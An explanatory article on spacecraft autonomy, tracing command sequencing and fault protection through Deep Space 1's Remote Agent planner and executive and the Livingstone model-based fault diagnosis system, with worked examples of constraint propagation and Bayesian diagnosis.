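# Onboard spacecraft autonomy from Remote Agent to Mars rover planning

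## How spacecraft were commanded before they could plan

Onboard autonomy means that software on the spacecraft makes operating decisions that people on Earth would otherwise make. Some are narrow, such as which way a rover should steer around a rock. Others are broad, such as which observations to attempt today, in what order, and what to drop if power runs short. In May 1999, NASA let Remote Agent, an experimental program aboard the probe Deep Space 1, make broad decisions for a few days. Since October 2023, a scheduling program on the Perseverance rover has routinely arranged activities on Mars. Both depart from an older practice that is still the usual way to run a distant spacecraft. People on Earth write a command sequence, which is a list of commands mostly with fixed times, then check it and transmit it, and the spacecraft executes it.

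### Distance, antennas and slow computers

A radio command takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Perseverance, according to NASA, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. An operator who saw a wheel begin to slip would be seeing it after that delay, and a correction would take as long again to arrive. On 15 May 1999, two days before Remote Agent took over, Deep Space 1 was about 118 million kilometres away and a signal needed 13 minutes for the round trip, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999).

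Farther out, some failures are over before anyone on Earth can learn of them. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the example of a valve on Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, that fails to close after raising the pressure in the fuel tanks. Because signals from Saturn take well over an hour to reach Earth, the pressure could climb to a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived.

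The delay matters more because usually nobody is listening. NASA communicates with its distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas at three sites around the world that missions have to share. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, reports that Cassini's designers planned for eight hours of contact once a week outside busy periods. Between sessions, a spacecraft typically listens for slow transmissions through an antenna that covers all directions. It may also broadcast, but there is no assurance that anyone has received the signal, so it generally cannot call for prompt help.

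The shortage has continued beyond the 1990s. *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA's Growing Space Exploration Program*, a report by NASA's inspector general, counts 14 working antennas for more than 40 missions, with demand at times 40 percent above supply. Over five years, missions received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer hours than they requested. Mission managers negotiate the schedule among themselves months in advance.

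Spacecraft also have slower computers than engineers have on their desks. Radiation corrupts memory and damages ordinary chips, so builders choose processors that can withstand it, and these are much slower than commercial ones. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes to work out a plan on Deep Space 1's computer, and that its programs together used 45 percent of the processor during planning. Two decades later, NASA slides on Perseverance still listed limited power and processing among the rover's difficulties.

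### Writing a command sequence

Mission planners first decide which investigations will happen when. Science teams compete for the time because planetary missions are rare. Sequence writers then turn each investigation into timed commands. To photograph an asteroid, for example, they might command the spacecraft to turn to a certain direction at 14:00, switch its camera on at 14:20, take five pictures at 14:30, switch the camera off at 14:40, and turn its antenna back to Earth at 14:45.

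In the process Pell and colleagues describe, the people who write a command sequence often run it on a testbed, a ground copy or simulation of the spacecraft, to predict how the real one will respond. They revise the sequence if they dislike the prediction. The Deep Space Network then transmits the finished sequence, typically dozens or hundreds of commands, as one block, and an onboard program releases each command at its scheduled time. When the telemetry comes back, engineers compare it with the predictions and investigate any significant difference. A routine chain of commands can keep a spacecraft going for days or even weeks, according to ESA's *Adventures in time and space*.

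Every sequence must also follow the flight rules, the written restrictions on how people may operate the spacecraft. On Deep Space 1, one rule prohibited taking pictures while the engine was thrusting, and another prohibited turning during a communication window. Many rules come from quirks of the design or from problems that engineers found in development and never fully fixed, according to *FRESH*, the documentation of a rule-checking program at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A mission can have hundreds or thousands of rules, too many to check by hand in the time available.

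Software has therefore helped with the checking for decades. One JPL program, SEQ_GEN, takes a file of requested actions, generates the commands, predicts their effects and warns of broken rules, as Tech Briefs' *Software for Sequencing Spacecraft Actions* explains. Flight rules in this form can show that a sequence is wrong but, as Bernard and colleagues point out, cannot produce a correct one, so the user edits the sequence and reruns the program until it is valid. Mistakes still get through. According to Morgan, a sequence can contain a command that accidentally switches off the radio receiver, or commands that switch on more equipment than the power source can supply.

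Fixed times are also a problem because nobody on Earth knows exactly how long each activity will take. If the turn towards the asteroid usually lasts 12 minutes but might last 18, the writer has to allow at least 18, because a picture taken in mid-turn is worthless. On most days the extra minutes are wasted. The problem is worse for rovers. Barrett, Knight and colleagues (2004) observe in *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* that operators never know exactly how much time and energy a Mars rover will need for a drive, because they can only find out how loose the ground is by driving over it. Cautious operators therefore allow enough time and battery charge for a bad drive. When the drive goes well, a fixed sequence cannot use the leftover time and charge for another activity.

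The spacecraft also receives the commands without the reasons for them. Daniel Dvorak, a JPL engineer, complained in a 2008 abstract in JPL's *Publications* that the objectives, the health constraints and the dependencies between activities stay in the planning process on the ground. A spacecraft with the list above has no record that the 14:00 turn was for the 14:30 pictures, so if the turn fails, the camera still takes five pictures of empty sky.

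### Fault protection and safe mode

Sequence writers assume the spacecraft will be healthy. Onboard software called fault protection detects failures and responds to them. Its basic component is a monitor, which compares a measurement, such as a temperature, with a preset threshold. Many monitors count consecutive bad readings so that a single stray value doesn't trigger a response. When the count passes its limit, the monitor starts a response that engineers programmed in advance.

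Engineers deliberately limited what this software did. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of the laboratory's preferred practice, reserves onboard responses for failures that people on the ground cannot practically handle, or that need action within two weeks. People do all the diagnosis. To keep the design manageable, engineers may assume that only one fault happens at a time.

The general-purpose response to a fault is safe mode. The spacecraft abandons its command sequence, turns off nonessential equipment, turns to an attitude that keeps it from overheating or freezing, switches to an antenna that doesn't need precise pointing, and waits for commands from Earth. Under JPL's practice, it must be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks and must not resume a normal sequence on its own.

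A minor problem can trigger safe mode. In January 1999, while Cassini was cruising to Saturn, a star very near the edge of its star camera's view helped inflate the estimated pointing error. The error lasted longer than the 50 seconds the software allowed, so Cassini went into safe mode (NASA, 1999). In November 2010, with Cassini in orbit around Saturn, another safe mode stopped all science and made the mission miss a planned close look at the moon Titan, as Space.com reported in *Cassini Spacecraft Malfunction Prevents Flyby of Saturn's Moon Titan*. The spacecraft survived both times, and for most of a mission that is worth the lost observations, since there is usually another chance to observe.

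### When the sequence must go on

To enter orbit, a spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine within a short window and slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it stops to wait for instructions, it will fly past the planet. During such critical events, JPL reverses its usual priorities and puts completing the event above the spacecraft's safety. Fault protection may interrupt the sequence to deal with a failure, but the sequence then continues.

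Cassini's arrival at Saturn was the hardest case that engineers were considering in the 1990s. According to *Challenge*, a University of Washington lecture slide from the period, Saturn would block contact with Earth, the window was about an hour, and the engines would have been idle for years. In the solution Pell and colleagues describe, if the main engine shut down, the flight software would switch to the backup engine and restart the same sequence. It would also recalculate the remaining change in speed, accounting for the effect of the first burn and the spacecraft's new position.

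This was real autonomy, but engineers built it for one phase of one mission. They designed the command sequence and the flight software together because the software had to interpret the same commands differently on a second attempt. Bernard and colleagues add that the cost of such work limited it to critical sequences, and that in quieter phases the spacecraft usually had to wait for the ground team after a fault. Both groups were building Remote Agent and had an interest in contrasting it with earlier systems, but JPL's 1995 practice made the same distinction between critical events and everything else.

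### From feedback to goals

Spacecraft were acting on their own measurements long before 1999. Attitude control, which keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way, is the clearest example. Operators specify a direction, sensors measure the actual one, and the software fires thrusters or changes the speed of spinning wheels until the two match. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the result of each action feeds back into the next. Fault protection works in a similar way, but it compares measurements with a threshold instead of a direction.

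Bernard and colleagues drew on this history when they discussed the risks of Remote Agent. They wrote that its behaviour was "not qualitatively different" from that of attitude control or fault protection, and that engineers could gain confidence in it in the same way, through testing. The comparison is fair, since all three command the spacecraft according to its present state. The claim about testing is harder to accept in full. An attitude controller works on one quantity, and fault protection uses prewritten responses. Software that chooses activities can produce combinations that nobody has written down or examined, and there are far more of those to test.

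That choice of activities was new, and it needed a different kind of instruction. A goal is a result that operators ask the spacecraft to bring about, leaving the commands to its software. *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (Dvorak, Gersh and colleagues, 2006) defines a goal as a verifiable statement of what the operator wants to happen, not how, and counts flight rules as part of what the operator wants. Instead of five timed commands, the science team would send a request to photograph the asteroid some time this week.

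Two programs do the remaining work. One of them, the planner, chooses activities and sets their times to meet the goals and respect the constraints. When people have already chosen the activities, engineers often call such a program a scheduler. The planner starts with the picture-taking. The camera has to point at the asteroid throughout, so the planner adds a period of steady pointing and, if the spacecraft will be facing elsewhere, a turn before it. It then schedules the whole group for a time when the engine is off and no communication window rules out the turn.

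The second program, the executive, carries out the plan by turning each activity into commands and checking the results. To take the pictures, it commands each snapshot while checking that the camera stays on. It ends the pointing when the last picture is complete, rather than at a fixed time. If the camera is off, the executive tries to switch it on again, and the plan includes some slack for such repairs.

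Remote Agent was also model-based. In ordinary flight software, knowledge of the particular spacecraft is spread throughout the instructions. Model-based software keeps that knowledge in a separate description, the model, which a general reasoning engine uses. The model includes the requirement that the camera face its target and the flight rules about thrusting and turning. The planner uses these rules to produce good plans, whereas previously they served only to reject bad sequences. The next mission can in principle keep the engine and write a new model. The danger is that the planner relies on the model, so it does not apply a rule that the modellers forgot, even one that any experienced sequence writer would have followed without thinking.

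### The pressures of the 1990s

Sequencing worked, but it took a lot of people. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) reported that Galileo, which went to Jupiter, and Cassini each cost more than a billion dollars and needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people for the life of the mission. They attributed the size of the crews mainly to the effort of preparing for extraordinary situations. If they were right, automating only the routine work would not have shrunk the crews much.

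NASA's budgets were falling, and in 1992 its Administrator, Daniel Goldin, responded by adding the word "cheaper" to the agency's slogans, according to the National Academies' *Technology*. NASA now wanted missions that cost under 100 million dollars, took two or three years to develop and flew with small ground teams. But under the old method of commanding, a smaller team still had just as much work to do. Operating Sojourner, the small rover that landed on Mars in 1997, exhausted its team within two months, and Muscettola and colleagues report that tired operators made commanding errors and lost chances for science. More missions would also mean less antenna time for each. Rayman gave this as a reason for testing Remote Agent, because a spacecraft that did more of its own work could leave the Deep Space Network free to serve others.

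NASA announced the New Millennium Program in early 1995 to flight-test the new technology that low-cost missions needed. JPL's *Bold New Space Flight Technologies in Review for 21st Century* describes a plan for three demonstration missions about a year apart, the first in late 1997 or early 1998. Testing took priority over science on these flights so that a project manager with an irreplaceable planetary mission would not have to be the first to trust an unproven device. On-board decision making was among the technologies the program wanted. JPL's *New Millennium Program* explains that, after the launch vehicle, the operations team was a significant part of a mission's budget, and that the ideal was a small team or none.

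The program's later record was mixed. SpaceNews counted at least two missions that NASA cancelled for exceeding their budgets and one, Deep Space 2, that crashed on Mars with its host spacecraft. The first flight, Deep Space 1, went much better. It carried twelve new technologies, and by mid-May 1999 its team had tried all but Remote Agent.

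## Remote Agent's planner and executive, 1995 to 1999

Remote Agent's developers had worked on it for four years before it ran on Deep Space 1. Soon after NASA announced the New Millennium Program, spacecraft engineers at JPL challenged artificial intelligence researchers from JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center to produce a complete autonomous controller in five months. The test was a simplified version of Cassini's arrival at Saturn, run on a simulated spacecraft. The software had to get the spacecraft into orbit even if any single piece of hardware failed. The team called the project NewMAAP, for New Millennium Autonomy Architecture rapid Prototype.

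With so little time, the researchers combined existing programs instead of designing one unified system. Pell, Bernard and colleagues write in *An Autonomous Spacecraft Agent Prototype* that these were general-purpose programs that had each handled part of such a problem before, and that the main difficulty was connecting them. The planner used a scheduling system called HSTS. The executive ran on RAPS, a language that other groups used for mobile robots, and a third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Each program needed a description of the spacecraft in its own form. Describing the same engine several times tended to bring out details that one description would have missed, but Pell and colleagues also warned that the descriptions could become inconsistent.

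The demonstration succeeded in the autumn of 1995. The planner's schedule for a normal arrival had 200 time intervals, and when the simulated engine burn was interrupted, the planner produced a new schedule with 123. It needed less than 15 minutes on a workstation. Deep Space 1 then adopted Remote Agent as part of its flight software, and the researchers joined the flight software team in December 1995. They expected Remote Agent to control the spacecraft during its cruise to an asteroid and a comet, and during the encounters.

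In March 1997 the mission overhauled its flight software and adopted that of Mars Pathfinder, the lander then carrying Sojourner to Mars. Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for at most six days during a quiet part of the cruise, and its developers had to minimize their dealings with the flight team. Bernard and colleagues report the decision but give no reason for it. By their accounts, the prototype had cost $500,000, its development as flight software had cost $4.5 million, and the experiment would cost another $3 million, so more than half of the money was spent before the change. Much of Remote Agent's software carried over, but the team now described only the equipment that the experiment needed, chiefly the ion engine, the camera, attitude control and some of the power switches.

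### Timelines, tokens and compatibilities

The planner's model represents the spacecraft as a fixed set of timelines. Each timeline describes one aspect, such as where the spacecraft is pointing or what the camera is doing, and has exactly one value at any moment. A token is one of those values together with the interval it occupies, for example "point at Earth" from 13:00 to 14:05. A finished plan fills every timeline for the whole planning period.

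Most planning research had treated actions as instant changes to the world and states as conditions that lasted until an action ended them. Muscettola and colleagues gave up the distinction after trying to apply it to attitude control. Holding a spacecraft in a precise direction, which looks like a state, may take more thruster firings than turning it, which looks like an action and can need only a burst at the beginning and another at the end. Their planner represents both as tokens, and either can have a duration, use power and impose conditions on other timelines.

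Some timelines represented goals instead of equipment, and others recorded the expected health of a device. Because the planner treated all tokens alike, operators could place a particular activity directly on a timeline, and the planner would add whatever else it required.

The requirements themselves are called compatibilities. A compatibility lists the tokens that must surround a given kind of token, and how they must line up in time. The one that Bernard and colleagues print for the ion engine has these conditions for a thrusting token:

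- An engine standby token ends at the moment thrusting begins.
- Another standby token begins at the moment thrusting ends.
- A token for constant pointing in the thrust direction covers the whole period.
- The activity uses 2,416 watts for as long as it lasts.

Engineers wrote the flight rules in the same form. A plan is legal only if every token in it has all its conditions met by other tokens.

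HSTS stores the growing plan and keeps track of time. It treats the start and end of each token as unknown numbers, and each timing requirement as a limit on the difference between two of them, of the form *a* ≤ *y* − *x* ≤ *b*. Suppose a turn lasts 15 minutes and the pictures immediately after it must begin between 14:20 and 14:40. The turn must then begin between 14:05 and 14:25. If a communication window rules out turning until 14:10, the earliest start moves to 14:10 and the pictures cannot begin before 14:25. HSTS carries each new limit through the network in this way, a process called constraint propagation. If communication lasted until 14:30, the turn would have no possible start time, which would show that the planner had made a bad decision somewhere.

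### One plan, step by step

For the flight, the team gave Remote Agent the goals of spending an hour a day on navigation and thrusting with the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A component called the mission manager stored the goals and passed the planner those that fell within the next planning period, along with the spacecraft's expected state at the start of that period.

Deep Space 1 navigated by photographing asteroids. A program called AutoNav worked out the spacecraft's position and course from those photographs. The planner's model didn't include the orbital calculations needed to choose the asteroids, so the planner queried AutoNav, which returned a list of asteroids to photograph. Each became a token not yet placed on the camera's timeline.

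When the planner places one of these tokens inside the hour set aside for navigation, the token's compatibility requires the camera to be healthy, switched on and idle immediately before and after. It also reserves 140 watts and requires a constant-pointing token aimed at that asteroid for the whole imaging period. If the plan has no such constant-pointing token, the planner adds one.

The new pointing token has conditions too. One turn must point the spacecraft at the asteroid, and another must turn it away afterwards. Each turn has to start from the spacecraft's current direction and end in the direction it will hold next. The turn's duration depends on both directions, so once they are set, the planner gets the duration from the attitude control software, which also reports whether the turn is allowed. In this experiment, allowed turns were those that kept the solar panels towards the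 Sun.

Next comes thrusting. The spacecraft can point in only one direction at a time, so the thrust token, which needs constant pointing along the thrust direction, has to go before or after the pictures. The planner adds the standby periods on either side and checks that total power use never exceeds what the solar panels are expected to supply. When no goal requires another direction, a default goal keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth. A simple plan with one asteroid would look like this:

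| Timeline | Before | Turn | Navigation | Turn | Thrusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Point at Earth | Earth to asteroid | Point at asteroid | Asteroid to thrust direction | Point in thrust direction |
| Camera | Idle | Idle | Idle, take images, idle | Idle | Idle |
| Ion engine | Standby | Standby | Standby | Standby | Standby, thrust, standby |
| Power for imaging or thrusting | None | None | 140 watts | None | 2,416 watts |

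The planner adds the turn to the asteroid, even though the goals do not mention it, because taking the images requires pointing at the asteroid and pointing requires the turn. If there is no room for one of the requested asteroids, the planner can reject that request and still complete the plan.

The last item the planner scheduled was its own next run. Planning required an up-to-date estimate of the spacecraft's orbit, which was based on the new pictures, so it had to come after both the pictures and the estimate. Muscettola and colleagues expected planning to take up to eight hours for a week of operations, and the engine might have to thrust more than 92 percent of the time for the spacecraft to reach its targets. The spacecraft could not sit idle for that long, so the executive had to keep carrying out the old plan while the planner prepared the new one.

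### Searching for a plan

In practice, the planner often has several ways to satisfy a condition and cannot tell immediately which will work. It starts from a partial plan with only the goals and the starting state, and treats anything missing as a flaw. A flaw might be a goal without a place on a timeline, or a condition that no token meets yet.

In each cycle, the planner selects a flaw, adds constraints that would fix it, and has HSTS work out the consequences. If the constraints contradict each other, the planner uses chronological backtracking, undoing its most recent decision and trying the next alternative. If that decision has no alternatives left, it goes back to the one before. The planner stops when no flaws remain.

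Engineers guided the search with heuristics, simple rules that gave each flaw a numerical priority when it appeared. They kept the heuristics separate from the model because the model had to be true of the spacecraft whatever the goals were, while the heuristics only had to make the search fast enough. This also let spacecraft engineers check the flight rules without understanding how the search worked. But a new model usually needed new heuristics, which still took a planning specialist to write.

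Chronological backtracking revises the latest decision first, even if that decision has nothing to do with the problem. If the third decision made a good plan impossible but the contradiction only appears at the thirtieth, the planner has to try the alternatives for every decision in between before it reconsiders the third. Programmers call this thrashing, and it can use up all the time available.

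Researchers disagreed about whether this kind of planning could ever be practical. In 1987 David Chapman had proved that a standard form of the planning problem was NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps computing time from growing explosively in the worst cases. He doubted that the cases met in practice would be easy. Successful applications had mostly avoided the problem by having people write networks of tasks in advance, which the software then fitted together. Muscettola and colleagues replied that Deep Space 1 had too many combinations of goals and operating modes for that. They pointed to experiments on related logic problems in which the hard cases clustered near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, and argued that most real problems would lie away from that boundary. Their planner had produced a plan with 156 tokens after a search of 649 steps, about a third of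 which did not lead to the final plan.

The planner's later record supports both sides. The flight plans were smaller, with 50 to 80 tokens, and the planner could produce them. But Bernard and colleagues report that many new planner problems appeared in the last four months before the flight, and that in the vast majority the planner was working correctly but thrashed until its time ran out. One cause was that the team had compressed its main scenario from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities. Less slack plausibly moves a planning problem closer to the boundary where the hard cases are. This is a problem for spacecraft because busy schedules are the ones people would most like software to handle.

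### How the executive carried out a plan

A token such as "take navigation images" is too general for a camera to execute, so the executive broke each token into smaller tasks and then into single commands, which it sent to the ordinary flight software. It ran many tasks at once, each in its own thread, a part of a program that can wait or continue independently of the others. One thread could keep the spacecraft pointed in a fixed direction while another took pictures and a third monitored a power switch.

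For the flight version, the team replaced RAPS with its own language, Execution Support Language (ESL). An ESL procedure specifies a result and alternative methods of reaching it, depending on the situation. For example, in the procedure for thrusting at a given level, if the engine is in standby, the executive makes sure that the necessary power is on, sets the thrust level and waits for confirmation before switching attitude control to the mode that steers by swivelling the engine. If the engine is already thrusting, the executive only needs to send a single command to change the level. In any other state, the procedure reports failure.

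A task that needed a switch to stay on placed a property lock on it. The executive kept a database of each device's state. If the switch appeared to have gone off, the executive interrupted every task that depended on the lock and tried to turn the switch back on. The tasks resumed if it succeeded in time. Locks also revealed conflicts in which one task needed a switch on while another needed it off.

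The executive also had some freedom over timing. The planner left start and end times as ranges wherever it could, and the executive chose the actual times as events unfolded. Each choice narrowed the ranges of later tokens, so the executive had to propagate constraints itself while the plan was running. This took processor time, and the executive could not respond separately to two events that were closer together than the time it needed to process one. To keep the delay short, the planner removed redundant constraints from the finished network.

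This flexibility was useful for thrusting, for example, because nobody could predict exactly how long the ion engine would take to start, or therefore how much thrust each period would deliver. Muscettola and colleagues had the planner include more thrusting tokens than might be necessary. The executive added up the thrust achieved and, once it had enough, skipped the remaining tokens and their turns.

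### When the camera will not switch on

For example, when the executive reaches the point in the plan for taking navigation images, it sends the command to switch on the camera. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, also receives the command and predicts that the sensors will show a closed switch and a flow of current. If the readings don't match, Livingstone finds the most likely explanation and reports it to the executive, which then requests a repair.

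The repair may be to resend the command, reset a device or switch to other equipment. Livingstone supplies one action at a time. The executive carries it out, and Livingstone checks the result before supplying another. If the camera comes on, the executive goes back to taking pictures, and the plan still holds as long as the planner allowed the task enough spare time.

On Deep Space 1, one electronics board handled communication with both the mechanism that swivelled the engine and the one that turned the solar panels. Restarting the board could fix a fault in the engine mechanism, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues use this case to argue that a repair must account for everything else the spacecraft is doing. The executive therefore sent Livingstone the conditions that current tasks still needed, and Livingstone searched for the least demanding repair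 that preserved them.

If every repair fails, Livingstone diagnoses the camera as unusable, and the executive can no longer complete the task. Later parts of the plan may also be invalid because they assumed a working camera. The executive abandons the whole plan and puts the spacecraft into standby. It then sends the planner the spacecraft's current condition, including the loss of the camera, and requests a new plan. The planner plans for as many of the original goals as can be met without pictures. When the new plan is ready, the executive leaves standby and starts carrying it out.

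In standby, as in safe mode, normal work stops, but the spacecraft waits for its own planner instead of for Earth, and the ordinary fault protection software does not treat standby as a fault. A delay of an hour or so is much better than waiting for the next contact with the ground, and it does little harm during a cruise, but it could ruin a flyby. Muscettola and colleagues acknowledged that if a plan failed during the comet encounter, the comet would be out of sight before a new plan was ready, and all the science would be lost. Remote Agent's developers therefore put much of their effort into the local repairs, which could keep the old plan running. Bernard and colleagues judged the planner of 1999 unsuitable wherever the spacecraft needed a new plan within seconds or a few minutes.

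### Fitting Remote Agent into the computer

Deep Space 1's main processor ran at 20 megahertz and had 128 megabytes of memory. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent received 32 megabytes of it, when the team did not know whether that would be enough. In ground tests it used as much as 29 megabytes. The executive and Livingstone together used about 20 percent of the processor. During the 50 to 90 minutes the planner worked, 45 percent was in use, so the planner accounted for more than half of that. Remote Agent ran at a low priority, just below the ordinary command sequencer.

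The choice of programming language made this harder. The researchers had written Remote Agent in Lisp, which was popular in artificial intelligence, because they knew it well and already had a great deal of code in it. The rest of Deep Space 1's flight software was in C. A Lisp program normally includes its development tools, including a compiler, a debugger and a window system, which the spacecraft did not need. The team removed these and compressed the remainder to about a third of its size, or 4.7 megabytes. Commands travelled to the spacecraft at about one kilobit per second, so even the compressed file would take more than ten hours of continuous transmission.

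Many of the early faults came from combining Lisp and C. The two compilers arranged data differently in memory, so values passed between Lisp and C code could arrive garbled. Lisp also switched between its threads using a frequent interrupt that the spacecraft's software design did not permit, so the team reworked the mechanism to use a slower signal. Later problems came from the operating system, VxWorks. Some functions that Lisp relied on were missing, and others behaved unexpectedly. These faults tended to surface as the team moved to more realistic testbeds, where it was harder to see what the program was doing.

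A team starting in C would have avoided most of these problems, and none of them was a flaw in planning as a method. By early 2000 the developers had already rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++, and they expected to move the executive to C within the year. But a mission adopting Remote Agent in 1997 would have had to accept the language along with the method.

### A difference of degree or of kind

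Bernard and colleagues had likened Remote Agent's behaviour to that of existing fault protection. Cassini's fault protection was the most advanced of the time, so it is a fair test of the comparison. According to Pell and colleagues, Cassini's engineers wrote down the pattern of readings that would reveal each fault they foresaw and a response to it, and the spacecraft could change its plan on board only in a couple of cases they had prepared.

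Remote Agent relied partly on responses prepared in advance. People had written the executive's procedures, and standby was also a prepared response. Many of the executive's repairs, such as repeating a command or resetting a device, would have been familiar to Cassini's engineers. After a failure, however, the planner could produce a plan that no engineer had seen.

Remote Agent's developers saw this as its main attraction. Muscettola and colleagues argued that over a long mission the possible combinations of failures become too numerous to prepare a response to each. A spacecraft designed on the usual assumption of one fault at a time is poorly prepared when two occur together. This is a good argument for Remote Agent, but it depends on the planner doing something that prewritten responses cannot. The team could not easily make this argument and also maintain that nothing fundamental had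 changed. Pell and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the later report, had called the design "a dramatic leap ahead in autonomy capability" over Cassini.

Bernard and colleagues also wrote that Remote Agent's behaviour could be predicted "within an envelope", like that of fault protection. But in the same report's section on lessons learned, they conceded that no method yet existed for describing how it would behave in new situations, and that they found it difficult to specify the limits within which it was sure to act correctly. Their claim of predictability would therefore not have reassured a cautious project manager.

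Nayak and colleagues listed Remote Agent's ability to create "new untested sequences" among the perceived risks of using it. The team responded by testing it in layers, running many cases on fast, simple simulators and a few on the most realistic hardware.

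## Livingstone and model-based diagnosis, 1996 onward

Livingstone, the program that diagnosed faults for Remote Agent, grew out of research on troubleshooting electronic circuits. Some diagnostic programs of the time, such as the medical program MYCIN, used human experts' rules of thumb to link symptoms to causes. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) instead describes a method that needs only a description of a system's parts and their correct behaviour, along with an observation of what the system did. The program then works out which failures would explain the difference. This suits a new spacecraft, because no expert has yet seen one like it break down.

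### Conflicts and candidates

In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), de Kleer and Williams explained the reasoning with a small circuit of three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). With the inputs they chose, each multiplier should produce 6. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A1, M1 and M2 form one conflict, because together they would have produced 12 rather than 10. A1, M1, M3 and A2 form the other. If A1 and M1 are working, M2 must have produced 4 to give a total of 10. If M3 and A2 were also working, A2's output would be 4 plus 6, or 10, but it is actually 12.

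A candidate is a set of failed components that would explain all the observations, so it has to include at least one member of every conflict. Adding more failures to a candidate only produces another candidate, so the program keeps only those that contain no smaller candidate. The four here are A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with A2, and M2 with M3. M2 cannot be the only failure, since its wrong result would also have changed A2's output. The most useful next measurement is M1's result, because it separates the two single-fault candidates.

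Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components such that assuming those components are abnormal and all others are normal makes the system description consistent with the observations. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every conflict. His procedure for finding them could miss some, an error that Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected.

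Neither theory required a list of the ways a component can fail. This helps with unforeseen failures, but it isn't enough for choosing repairs. Resending a command may fix a switch that missed the first one, but not a switch that has welded shut. Livingstone therefore gave each component several modes, some normal and some failed. It diagnosed the spacecraft by assigning one mode to every component so that the combination was consistent with the spacecraft's commands and sensor readings.

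### Livingstone's models

Brian Williams, who had worked on the circuit program, developed Livingstone with Pandurang Nayak at NASA's Ames Research Center. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes each component as a state machine, a set of modes with transitions between them. For example, an electronic driver that operates a valve can be on, off, resettable or failed. It passes commands to the valve when it is on but not when it is off. A reset command moves it from resettable back to on. At each step, a component makes either its normal transition, which depends on the commands, or one of its failure transitions.

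Within each mode, the model describes behaviour in general terms instead of exact numbers. For instance, a closed valve has no flow in or out. Bernard and colleagues point out that such a model cannot predict how well a spacecraft would fly with a failed thruster, but the direction of the errors in its orientation is enough to identify the failed thruster. Small inaccuracies in the engineers' figures don't affect the conclusion. Sensors produce numbers, so programs called monitors sort them into ranges such as low, nominal and high, or into symptoms such as a positive pointing error, and Livingstone receives only these labels.

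Most components also have an unknown failure mode, which allows any behaviour. Readings that fit none of the modes engineers described still fit this one, so Livingstone can report that a component has failed without identifying how. Its model of Deep Space 1 had 57 components. Each of the 12 power switches had seven modes, but the power buses had only a normal mode, because engineers considered their failure too unlikely and too catastrophic to include.

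### Ranking and searching

Many combinations of modes may fit the same readings, so Livingstone ranks them by probability. For a candidate *c* and a set of readings *O*, Bayes' rule gives:

p(*c* | *O*) = p(*O* | *c*) × p(*c*) / p(*O*)

The prior, p(*c*), is the probability of those modes before anyone looks at the readings. If components fail independently, it is the product of the modes' individual probabilities. The probability p(*O*) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The term p(*O* | *c*) is the probability of the readings if the candidate is true. It is 0 if the candidate contradicts the readings and 1 if it guarantees them. It is harder to estimate when a candidate allows the readings without guaranteeing them, as the unknown mode always does, and Williams and Nayak wrote that estimating it then needed more research.

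Livingstone's model of the simulated spacecraft in NewMAAP, Remote Agent's 1995 prototype, had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows as many as 10⁴³ combinations of modes. Checking them all would take far too long, so Livingstone uses conflict-directed best-first search. It tests the most probable combination first. If that combination contradicts the readings, Livingstone identifies a conflict, a small group of modes responsible for the contradiction, and skips every other combination that contains the same group.

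In seven failure scenarios, Livingstone tested between 4 and 16 candidates and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. Each time it ended with two or three explanations instead of one, because the simulated spacecraft, like most real ones, had few sensors, and more would have added weight. Livingstone also coped with some unintended failures caused by bugs in the simulator.

### A switch that stays on

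Suppose the executive sends a command to switch off a camera. A position sensor on the switch still reads "on", and a current sensor measures 0.3 amps, which its monitor labels as nonzero. With illustrative probabilities, the main candidates are:

| Candidate | Prior | Probability of these readings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | about 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch missed the command | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
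| Current sensor has failed | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch is stuck on | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Position sensor is stuck on | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch has an unknown failure | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| Both sensors have failed | 0.000002 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |

The search starts by assuming that everything works. The current should then be zero, but the current sensor shows that the switch is on, so a working switch conflicts with a working current sensor. The next candidate, a missed command, explains both readings. A failed current sensor does not, because the position sensor also shows that the switch is on. A working switch therefore conflicts with a working position sensor too. The search then accepts a stuck switch. It never needs to test a failed position sensor alone, because that candidate still assumes that the switch and the current sensor both work.

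Dividing each product by their total gives the missed command a probability of about 91 percent and the stuck switch about 9 percent. The other two remaining explanations share less than half a percent. (The calculation leaves out factors close to 1 for components that work, and candidates that add an unnecessary failure to one in the table.)

To choose a repair, Livingstone searches the same model for the commands with the lowest total penalty that would produce the state the executive has requested. Suppose resending the command has a penalty of 1, and cutting power to a whole group of devices has a penalty of 20. Livingstone recommends resending first, because that should fix a missed command. If the readings still don't change, the switch either missed two commands in a row (probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001) or is stuck on (probability still 0.001). A stuck switch is now ten times as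 likely, so Livingstone recommends cutting power to the group, provided that the other devices can do without it.

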